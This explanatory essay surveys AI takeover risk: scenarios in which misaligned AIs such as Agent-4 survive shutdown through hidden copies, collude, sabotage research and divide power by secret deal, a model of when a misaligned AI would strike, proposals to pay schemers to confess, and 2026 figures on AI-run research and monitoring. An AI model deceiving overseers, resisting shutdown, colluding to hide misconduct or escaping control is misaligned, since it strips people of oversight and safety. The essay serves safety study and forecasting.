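Meanwhile, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 examine each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people. Agent-4 casts enough suspicion on Elara-3 that human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the president orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway. By then Agent-4 has copies elsewhere. It makes itself available to anyone and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it, and many nations let it direct drones and missiles.

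By December the two misaligned AIs, Deep-2 and Agent-4, put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and most of that depends on a war between humans. Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but the United States limits its retaliation and war doesn't break out. The two AIs then offer Elara-3 a deal in which Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets Earth and the last quarter of space on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts. The three AIs design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a public arms-control treaty and the secret bargain behind it.

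### Does rivalry protect people?

In this story, having a rival AI protects people up to a point. The president can shut down Agent-4 because a rival company has a comparable AI, and people survive because that AI is on their side. When Buterin argued that a second-strongest AI could defend people, Kokotajlo replied that the race ending of *AI 2027* has no friendly AI to fill that role. The newer scenario has one, but only because it assumes that alignment is a little easier. Without Elara-3's loyalty, three misaligned AIs would divide everything among themselves.

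Rivalry between humans has the opposite effect. Agent-4 gets its armies from governments that distrust the United States more than they distrust an AI. Most of these governments never learn about the secret bargain, and the authoritarian ones eventually lose power because of it.

The bargain is generous to the plotters. It guarantees Deep-2 50% of space and Agent-4 25%. If they instead attempted a takeover with a 10% chance of winning and divided the gains in the same two-to-one ratio, their expected shares would be about 7% and 3% of everything. The United States gives up three-quarters of space although it would probably win a war. In the scenario, it does so because Elara-3 is horrified by the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it serves, is reluctant to gamble. A real government might feel the same, or might consider a 90% chance of winning good enough. The author finds it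 hard to predict whether such a deal would hold or collapse into a world war.

A deal like this also requires very capable AIs. Each has to judge whether the others are sincere, and together they have to build an enforcer that none of them can corrupt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face struggled to work out who had sent a message. AIs only slightly better than human experts might want to ally with a rival company's AI but be unable to trust it, because they would know how hard it is to tell what an AI wants. They would find it much easier to cooperate temporarily against a common obstacle than to divide power permanently.

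A reader of the scenario complained that it doesn't explain how resources pass from companies to the AIs, since legal ownership might mean little by then. Another reader answered that the transfer happens when enough military force obeys an AI to stop anyone from taking the resources back. On that account, the deal benefits Agent-4 only because governments have already given it access to their weapons.

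| Question | *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* |
|---|---|
| How capable are the AIs at the decisive step? | Better than top experts in AI research, hacking and biology; Consensus-1, which makes the deal permanent in 2028, is more powerful still |
| How many copies run, and how fast? | Hundreds of thousands of Agent-4 and Deep-1 combined; over 300,000 AI researchers improving Elara-3; speed not given |
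| What access did people grant, and what did the AIs seize? | Granted: research at DeepCent, government work and, in many countries, drones and missiles. Seized: outside computers and hidden access to other countries' military software |
| Which AIs act together? | Agent-4 and Deep-2 from different companies, then both with Elara-3 under the deal |
| What do they still need people for? | National data centres, armies and political cover, then nearly a year of chip manufacturing |

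This ending is a partial takeover because people lose control of most of the future but keep their planet. The decisive step is probably the spread of Consensus-1 to most of the world's AI chips by the end of 2028. Until then, the treaty could still break down.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The clearest support for Barak would be monitors that keep reporting copies of themselves even when they have something to lose by doing so. Researchers could repeat the conditions of the Hugging Face attack in a sealed environment and change one thing at a time. They could give the agents an obvious way to alert a human, use a model with no training in collaboration, or tell one agent in fifty to watch the rest. If the agents mostly stayed silent because nobody had given them a way to report, an alert button should produce many reports. If each of 1,200 agents independently had even a 1%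 chance of reporting, at least one would almost certainly reveal the secret.

Kokotajlo's view would gain support if copies with unrelated assignments kept returning to the same aim, or if agents continued to help one another after doing so had stopped being useful for any of their tasks. It would be more serious still if a monitor understood what an agent was doing and lied to protect it. Wijk and colleagues mention that other developers' agents have also improvised message boards. The next thing to look for is agents from two developers, with no common task, hiding each other's misconduct from both companies.

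One well-documented lie by a monitor would show that this kind of collusion is possible, but a thousand honest reports would be weaker evidence that it isn't, because a model that recognised the experiment might report its copies there and protect them elsewhere.

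## Would AIs act early, and how long would the middle period last?

AI agents that agreed to act together would still have to choose when to attack. They would probably lose if they attacked as soon as they had any chance of winning. If they waited, they might become much stronger, but their developer might also replace them with a model with different goals.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin gives the case for waiting. AIs will make up a growing part of the economy and hold more hard power, so a later attempt is more likely to succeed. Greenblatt gives three reasons to move early. Other AIs with different goals may interfere. People may get organised, either because AIs have done enough safety research for them or because something frightens them into a strong response. The AIs may also be impatient, and one that wants to reach the stars might gamble rather than wait through a long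 human slowdown.

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that training may change an AI's goals by accident, however well the AI behaves, because training keeps adjusting the whole network. The essay calls this "goal decay" and suggests that an AI would weigh it against the rate at which its chances of success improve. Developers may also drop a model for reasons unrelated to its conduct, such as a better rival or a change of chief executive.

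### A model of the choice

The numbers in this model are invented, only to show how the reasons interact. A successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and serving obediently until people replace it is worth b. The AI's chance of winning is p0 now and p1 later, and q is the chance that its goals survive until then.

value of acting now = p0

value of waiting = q × p1 + (1 − q) × b

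Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of winning now and would have a 90% chance later, but there is only a 10% chance that its goals survive until then. Let b be the value it places on being replaced, as a fraction of the value of a takeover. If b is 0, waiting is worth 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and acting now is worth 0.10, so the AI attacks, although nine such attempts in ten would fail. If b is 0.05, waiting is worth 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135, so the AI holds back. The break-even point is about 0.011, so the AI waits if being replaced is worth more to it than just over 1% of a takeover.

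Such a small prize is enough only because the two options were nearly equal to begin with. If the AI's chance of winning now were 50%, b would have to be about 0.46. But an AI that expects its goals to last needs no prize to wait. With the original odds of winning, it waits whenever q is above about 11%. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* is in this position, but Clymer's U3 is not, because it expects stronger rivals within months.

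Impatience makes waiting less attractive. If the AI values any later outcome at only 70% of the same outcome today, waiting when b is 0.05 is worth about 0.095, so the AI attacks now instead.

A misaligned AI's chances of taking over may not improve with time. Greenblatt hopes safety measures can advance faster than AI capabilities, making a takeover less likely to succeed each month. The AI would then have to act early, when people might catch it, or keep doing useful work while its opportunity disappeared. He accepts that its chances could just as easily rise if capabilities grow too fast.

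AIs probably would not reason this neatly. In the replies to *Can the AI afford to wait?*, one reader expects some AIs to break out too soon and others to wait too long. Another thinks any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave fairly rationally.

Another reply is that AIs could also trade with people, ask for legal rights or argue openly for what they want, and their arguments might remain influential after the AIs are gone. All of these would raise b. But a commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guesses that AIs would value the best peaceful alternative at very close to zero. The commenter expects AIs' values to have almost nothing in common with people's, and doubts that people could convincingly commit to sharing the future with AIs.

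### Paying AIs to confess

People could try to raise b by promising something to AIs that cooperate, but rewarding obedience alone would achieve little. In the example, raising b from 0 to 0.05 stops an attack with a 10% chance of success, but the AI then keeps its secret and has a 9% chance of taking over later. The reward would reduce the risk by only one percentage point, and people would lose the warning that a failed attack could have given them.

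Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* therefore proposes paying AIs to reveal their misalignment. (A schemer is an AI that hides its misalignment and acts strategically to protect its goals.) The proposal opens with a story about CoCo-Q, a model that automates software engineering at an AI company in March 2028. CoCo-Q would like to seize power but knows it would fail, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages research that might expose it. It never attempts a takeover, and nobody learns that it is misaligned. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, which can automate all AI research, and this eventually leads to a takeover.

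Under the proposed deal, CoCo-Q would demonstrate how it deceives people, stop its sabotage, report the security holes it has found and explain the signals its copies use to collude. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation that looks after CoCo-Q's interests. CoCo-Q could spend the money on any harmless purpose, such as a cause it favours or computing power to think about its own values. Most of the money would stay invested until researchers had better tools for checking whether CoCo-Q had kept the deal.

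CoCo-Q might accept because its other options are poor. It will soon be obsolete, so it can influence the distant future only if a later AI takes over and favours CoCo-Q's goals. The two models might share goals by luck, or the later one might reward CoCo-Q for its help, but they can't make an agreement in advance. CoCo-Q could also tamper with its successor's training. Redwood Research doubts this would work, because CoCo-Q would have to secretly give its successor the goals it wants, which its own developer failed to do with CoCo-Q. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 succeeds at this. If Kokotajlo and colleagues are right that such tampering could work, an AI in Agent-4's position has much less reason to confess.

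How much people must offer an AI to confess depends on what it gives up by confessing. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over now, expects nothing from waiting, and thinks there is a 50% chance that people will give it the reward they promise. They would have to promise more than a fifth of the value of a takeover, which no company can offer. Redwood Research has in mind AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. By the same arithmetic, these AIs would accept about 2% of the value of a takeover. That is still an enormous amount if the AI always wants more, but a small one if it is easily satisfied.

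*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be easily satisfied in this sense. Each extra dollar would matter less to them than the one before, so they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The worked example gives an AI with wealth w, in dollars, this utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Suppose the AI's utility from x dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01x). This never rises above 1, so owning the universe is hardly better than having $500. Suppose also that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it x dollars to cooperate. Rebelling is worth 0.50, and cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The two are equal at about $393, so an offer of $394 makes cooperating the better choice. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, that offer is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

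The method leaves a lot of room for error in the AI's level of risk aversion. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient 10,000 times smaller would need $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for what it could do. An extremely risk-averse AI causes a different problem, because it would rather steal $10 with near certainty than take a 51% chance of $394.

A salary can deter an AI from attempting a takeover only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win, so no salary would work on an AI that is almost sure of winning. Developers would also have to instil caution in the AI. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that this is easier than instilling the right goals, because many degrees of caution would be enough and researchers can reward cautious choices accurately. But Cotra's worry about training applies here too. An AI could choose the safe option in every small gamble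 researchers gave it and still gamble when it had a chance to take over the world, and researchers could not test that case in advance.

### Would people keep their promise?

An AI has good reasons to doubt any offer. It can't sue if nobody pays, and people could seize money from an account they had opened for it. Redwood Research compares the problem with the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of war. Fearon argued that states fight wars that leave both sides worse off because each side hides what it knows and neither can bind itself to a settlement. Negotiating is also riskier for the AI, because the company learns the AI's secrets while the AI, by default, forgets the conversation.

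Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that developers have a strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing their misalignment. Safety researchers already put models in fake situations all the time, so an AI could reasonably suspect that any offer of a deal was another test. Some researchers would like companies to attach an "honest" tag to real offers and never use it for anything else. This would help, but companies would have to give up some useful deceptions to keep the tag credible.

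*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more hopeful about small, quick deals. The AI would provide evidence that people could check immediately, and in return would receive something it could verify immediately and they could not take back. Researchers could also tell every AI, including the well-behaved ones, to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that negotiating would not reveal whether an AI was misaligned.

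Larger promises must come from someone with the authority to make them. A safety group can't grant rights to a company's model, and a company can't bind a future government. One commenter expects that any government that took the risk seriously would strongly disapprove of private individuals negotiating with systems known to be misaligned.

In the one small experiment so far, described in Transformer, Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. When they offered a deal, the model accepted more than 75% of the time, and they donated the money. However, offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering the chance to take its objections to Fish.

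The experiment shows that a model will sometimes take an honest alternative when one exists, but it is weak evidence of what an AI with a secret plan to protect would do. Rewards could also backfire. If a company offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme to get evidence it could sell.

### Early attempts as warning shots

An AI that turns down every deal and attacks early may still help people if the attack fails. Greenblatt hopes that people could use a failed attack as evidence that AI is dangerous, then study it and test their countermeasures against it. He thinks such an attack might persuade even ruthless executives, because the AI would be threatening their own power.

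The first AI to attempt a takeover might also be easier to beat than the AIs in most stories. *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests it could be worse than people at many cognitive tasks and far better at others, with strange weaknesses like those of current models. If the tendency to plot grows gradually from one generation of models to the next, some models will probably plot before they are any good at it. But developers train models to stop whatever misbehaviour they detect, so they may be unable to detect the plotting that remains.

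A series of warnings would be dangerous because each would be a takeover attempt that could have succeeded. If ten AIs each made a separate attempt with a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. People therefore have to change something after the first or second failure, but they may not recognise it as a failed takeover attempt. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff found agents using an improvised message board and let the test continue. An AI like CoCo-Q might give no warning, because failed attempts at quiet sabotage look like ordinary bad research.

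### Months or years in the middle range

Deals and warnings both take time, so their value depends on how long AI stays moderately superhuman. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes how very fast progress could prevent a deal. A company might control its AI so well that the company needs no deal, and then, one training run later, have an AI so powerful that no deal would satisfy it.

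The length of the middle period also affects whether AIs would act early. Suppose a developer replaces its best model every six months, and each replacement has an even chance of keeping the old model's goals. If the period lasts a year, the goals have a 25% chance of surviving it. If it lasts three years, the chance is under 2%. With the same odds of winning as before and no payment, a misaligned AI would wait through the short period, but would rather attack at the start of the long one than wait for its end. A slow transition might therefore bring more early attempts by weak AIs, while a fast one might bring none until an AI was ready to win.

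Forecasters who expect a short middle period argue that AIs will improve AI software, which will make AIs better at research and speed up further improvements. Those who expect a longer one point to things this feedback loop can't easily speed up, such as experiments, training runs and chip production. The forecasts don't all cover the same stretch of progress.

| Forecast | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
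| *AI 2027* | The first AI better than any human at AI research | Superintelligence | 4 months, or 20 if progress is five times slower |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | AI that can replace a company's programmers | AI that matches top experts at nearly everything | Probably under 5 years |
| Cotra | AIs that could make some research progress alone | Research that would go faster without people | About 3 years |
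| Davidson's model, in Alexander's account | Near-human assistants across the economy | Human choices hardly matter | 3 to 4 years |

The AI Futures Project has since slowed the loop in its model. In the earlier version, AIs benefited from better software at once. In the new version, a developer has to train an AI before most improvements bring any benefit, which makes a very fast transition less likely.

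Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allows for delays that no model includes. In a quarter of his simulations, AI takes at least six months to go from replacing programmers to matching top experts. He thinks a transition of five years or more would be quite unlikely after properly accounting for the possibility that AIs eventually speed up chip design and production.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect adoption to take decades, would reject most of this timetable. But they are forecasting how slowly AI gains power across society, and a model could become superintelligent in a laboratory while hospitals still used software from 2020. If capabilities grow as fast as the timetable assumes and adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, AIs would pass through the middle period quickly and leave it with much less access than Production Web or the robot coup requires.

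### When it might begin, and how AI 2027 is doing

The AI Futures Project's main forecast is for the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Such an AI is only at the edge of the middle range, since it might still be poor at biology or politics. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, after coding agents improved faster than they had expected.

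Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier again and added a simpler way to calculate them. The method uses the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that this factor minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that the factor is now 2 and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and he thinks an automated coder would correspond to a factor of about 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the doubling time were 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, it would take about 15 months.

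Two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can complete, give similar dates. The forecasters find this encouraging but admit they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. Halstead also lowers the model's probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

All these forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down, the dates no longer apply.

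The group has also compared *AI 2027* with events since, and by its own measures, real progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the story. At 75% of the story's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The group thinks it was right about the growth of automated coding in early 2026. The story also put Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones, and the gap now looks like seven months.

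AI 2027 was wrong about other things. China does not seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does by mid-2026 in the story. American companies are probably less secure than the fictional OpenBrain. The largest error was about public attention to AI, at least on the survey chosen to measure it.

This is a good record for such a specific story, though the forecasters chose the measures, graded their own predictions and left some older ones out of the latest count. The record also covers only the years before AI takes over its own research, so nobody can yet grade the predictions for what follows. If events continue at 75% of the story's speed, its four-month middle period might last a little over five months, but things might go quite differently once the feedback loop starts.

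### How likely is takeover?

People could also deliberately lengthen the middle period. Greenblatt says he would be much more optimistic if developers paused around the point where AI can fully automate an AI company. People would then have time to study the systems and use them to do a large amount of safety research.

He has put numbers on how much such efforts matter. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five levels of effort:

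- Plan A: strong international cooperation allows about ten years of careful development.
- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years for safety work.
- Plan C: the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety.
- Plan D: a small team inside a largely indifferent company does what it can with little computing power.
- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, the most careful approach, and 75% under Plan E, the least careful. These are one person's judgements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, mentions that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a ranking of AI forecasts for 2025, which is impressive but doesn't test his judgement about an event that has never happened. His view that Plan E is more than ten times as risky as Plan A is more informative than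 either figure alone.

Both figures are for AI takeover in general, whether by moderately superhuman AI or by superintelligence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt suggests that the immediate chance of takeover may not be very high when AIs first automate a whole company, "because what are they going to do?" The chance then rises as the AIs become more capable, and perhaps as they escape or sabotage safety work. On that view, much of the risk would come towards the end of the middle period or after it.

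A separate risk estimate for the middle period would also depend on how forecasters counted a case like *AI 2027*, in which a moderately superhuman AI prepares the takeover and a superintelligent successor completes it. Most of the risk in that story would fall in the middle period if they dated the takeover by its preparation, but very little would if they dated it by the decisive step.

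## How much access AI systems have in 2026

AIs can prepare a takeover only with the access they have or can seize. The most detailed figures on that access come from AI companies, where both *AI 2027* and Clymer's story begin.

### Research inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development is done by its AI model, Claude. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI and described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. An engineer at AL3 might ask Claude for one piece of a program, check it and then ask for the next, while at AL4 she would ask for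 the whole program and look at it when it was finished.

In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It worked under close direction on roughly another two-thirds, which brought the share of work at AL3 or above to more than 90%. Anthropic found no area where Claude worked entirely alone.

Anthropic calculated these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. The figures also measure AI's share of the work rather than its share of the decisions, and an AI could lead a quarter of a company's tasks without choosing any of them.

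OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents choose very little. *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to release a model. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

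By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days (24.8 hours) for every day of human work, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents and is a poor guide to how many researchers they could replace. The agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the unclear cases.

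There are also small signs of dependence. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Fewer people came in 2026 because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. That team still exists and could presumably take this work back from the agents, though this would become harder if the people who knew how to do it left or forgot.

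OpenBrain, the fictional company in "AI 2027", would lose half its research speed if it had to work without its staff in June 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably lose far more than half of theirs in 2026, since their agents rely on people to choose the work and to help them when they get stuck.

### Good engineers, poor researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent does research without human help. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the findings. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the question behind each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, separate credit for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work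 as they would a conference submission.

They gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the original authors. But the agents tested the ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

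The agents also stopped too early, with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though the AI reviewers they consulted had not recommended acceptance once in dozens of rounds. When a reviewer criticised the research design, the agents mostly added a caveat and carried on. Both final papers broke the conference's technical rules, partly because the agents ignored a strict length limit.

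Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the two questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who predict that AI will change society slowly, worked on the study but did not grade the papers. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

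AIs do much better when a computer can check the answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly solved the test. Kirgis and colleagues also list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at making small models train faster or perform better on a fixed metric.

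In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 shapes its successor's goals, which is open-ended research of the kind these agents failed at. Other parts of the plot, such as hiding files or tampering with code, are engineering. An AI like those in the test might therefore be able to sabotage its developer's work long before it could build a loyal successor. It would also have to remember its instructions, and an agent that loses track of a page limit within six days would be unlikely to carry out a plot lasting months.

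### How much faster the research goes

To assess how much AI help speeds up Anthropic's work, METR staff later spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and reviewing internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

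According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best single measurement, based on Anthropic's own index of test scores, puts AI progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

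These numbers need converting before anyone can compare them with *AI 2027*. The story's progress multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which produces about half of all progress, so:

overall speed = (1 + multiplier) ÷ 2

If the overall speed has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, which corresponds to a multiplier of 2.6. METR's low and high figures correspond to multipliers of about 1.5 and 4.2. Agent-3 has a multiplier of 4 when it arrives in March 2027, so Anthropic could be almost level with the story or well behind it. The conversion assumes that computing power matters as much at Anthropic as at OpenBrain.

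In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks reality is several months ahead of the story, but the AI Futures Project had put progress at only 70–90% of the story's pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) Mowshowitz also mentions that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed things up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so even a well-informed forecaster appears to have been too cautious.

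Most of the gain in research speed comes from people who use AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. But METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

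Anthropic's employees reported a much bigger effect in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's productivity is different from the company's speed. Even if the estimate were right, the company might be working only twice as fast. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can get.

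The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, and that it does so faster than people can review it. A company that wanted to go faster would be tempted to let AI review the code too. OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, does this when it has Agent-3 check Agent-4's code.

### How far to trust these figures

METR's index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at real work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But the acceleration could be greater than METR estimates if further automation is already adding to it. METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible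 obstacles several times during the work and is not confident of this.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued, reasonably, that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse.

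METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*), so it had a financial interest in how people saw its progress. More broadly, what the public knows about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

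*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that test scores may not reflect how much research companies have really automated. It proposes better measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. A shift in a company's spending from researchers to computers would be evidence of automation that did not depend on anyone's opinion of how helpful the AI was.

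### Monitoring and switching off

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, 25 times as many as used the message board in the Hugging Face attack. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, a total of at least 21,000.

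A separate system looks for problems that develop gradually or across several agents. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases (roughly one in 2,000) go to people. This could work well if the automated reviewers pick the right 50. But if they tend to excuse the same behaviour, as copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did when they investigated one another, people will never see most of what the reviewers miss.

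During a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety. Safety received about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research. These figures are coincidentally close to the fictional NeuroMorph's 4% and 9%. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic's figures are conservative because the company counts work as capability work if it helps safety and capability equally.

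People at AI companies can still take access away. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. On 7 August, it restricted its new model, Astra, because early evidence suggested it might be dangerously good at hacking. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week.

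But other models used most of those chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A company can evidently restrict one model without slowing its research much. This makes restrictions easier to adopt, but it also means that restricting the most worrying model gains little time. In Clymer's story, OpenEye would need almost six months to remove U3 from its data centres. OpenAI had an easier task, because its agents were not trying to keep control of the company.

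### Outside the AI companies

AI has also spread quickly in ordinary software work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produces 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes to a program) on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. According to Anthropic's study of Claude Code users, the share of GitHub projects with any coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. These users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

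Anthropic also interviewed 58 of its business customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds, for a report published in November. According to a Japanese summary on HeadTopics (2026), only two had laid people off because of AI, but about two-thirds had hired fewer people. Of 100 programs that customers had built with AI for their own use, 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced software they already had. Anthropic's customers are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most businesses, so these answers are a poor guide to the whole economy.

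One of the customers, a law firm, uses AI but doesn't let it act alone. AI writes the first drafts of some documents, which a junior and a senior lawyer then correct together. The AI has no power to send anything, and if it stopped working, the lawyers would go back to writing their own drafts. A survey of adoption would count this firm as a user, just as it would count a firm that let AI write to courts and move clients' money by itself.

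The companies in Production Web are well past this stage, but today's models still struggle with long tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index report finds that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. It also finds that Claude is good at large parts of some occupations, including data entry and database design, so a few jobs may be much closer to full automation than the average job.

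AI's access in armed forces is harder to estimate because governments keep much of their military AI secret. A country could use AI for air defence or military supply without publishing anything like Anthropic's index. The vast robot armies in Greenblatt's coup scenario almost certainly do not exist yet, because factories made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Drones are far more common, but a human-piloted drone gives an AI no power unless the AI can hack it.

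### How capable today's systems are

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need to do the task, not how long the model can keep running. Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, which METR describes as the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks.

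The true figure for that model could therefore be higher, and the figures for newer models could be even higher. Some of the strongest systems are not public. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released by the time of METR's assessment. Tests of public models may therefore be several months behind the models companies use internally, and a takeover like Agent-4's would begin with those internal models.

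A model can have a long time horizon without being moderately superhuman. METR measures time horizons on tasks with clear goals and at a 50% success rate, which is too low for work that nobody checks. Today's best systems may already match experts in hacking and some kinds of programming, but their poor results on open-ended research suggest they don't yet match the best experts in most computer-based work.

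METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and KSL quotes its view that the company's public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further and says Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

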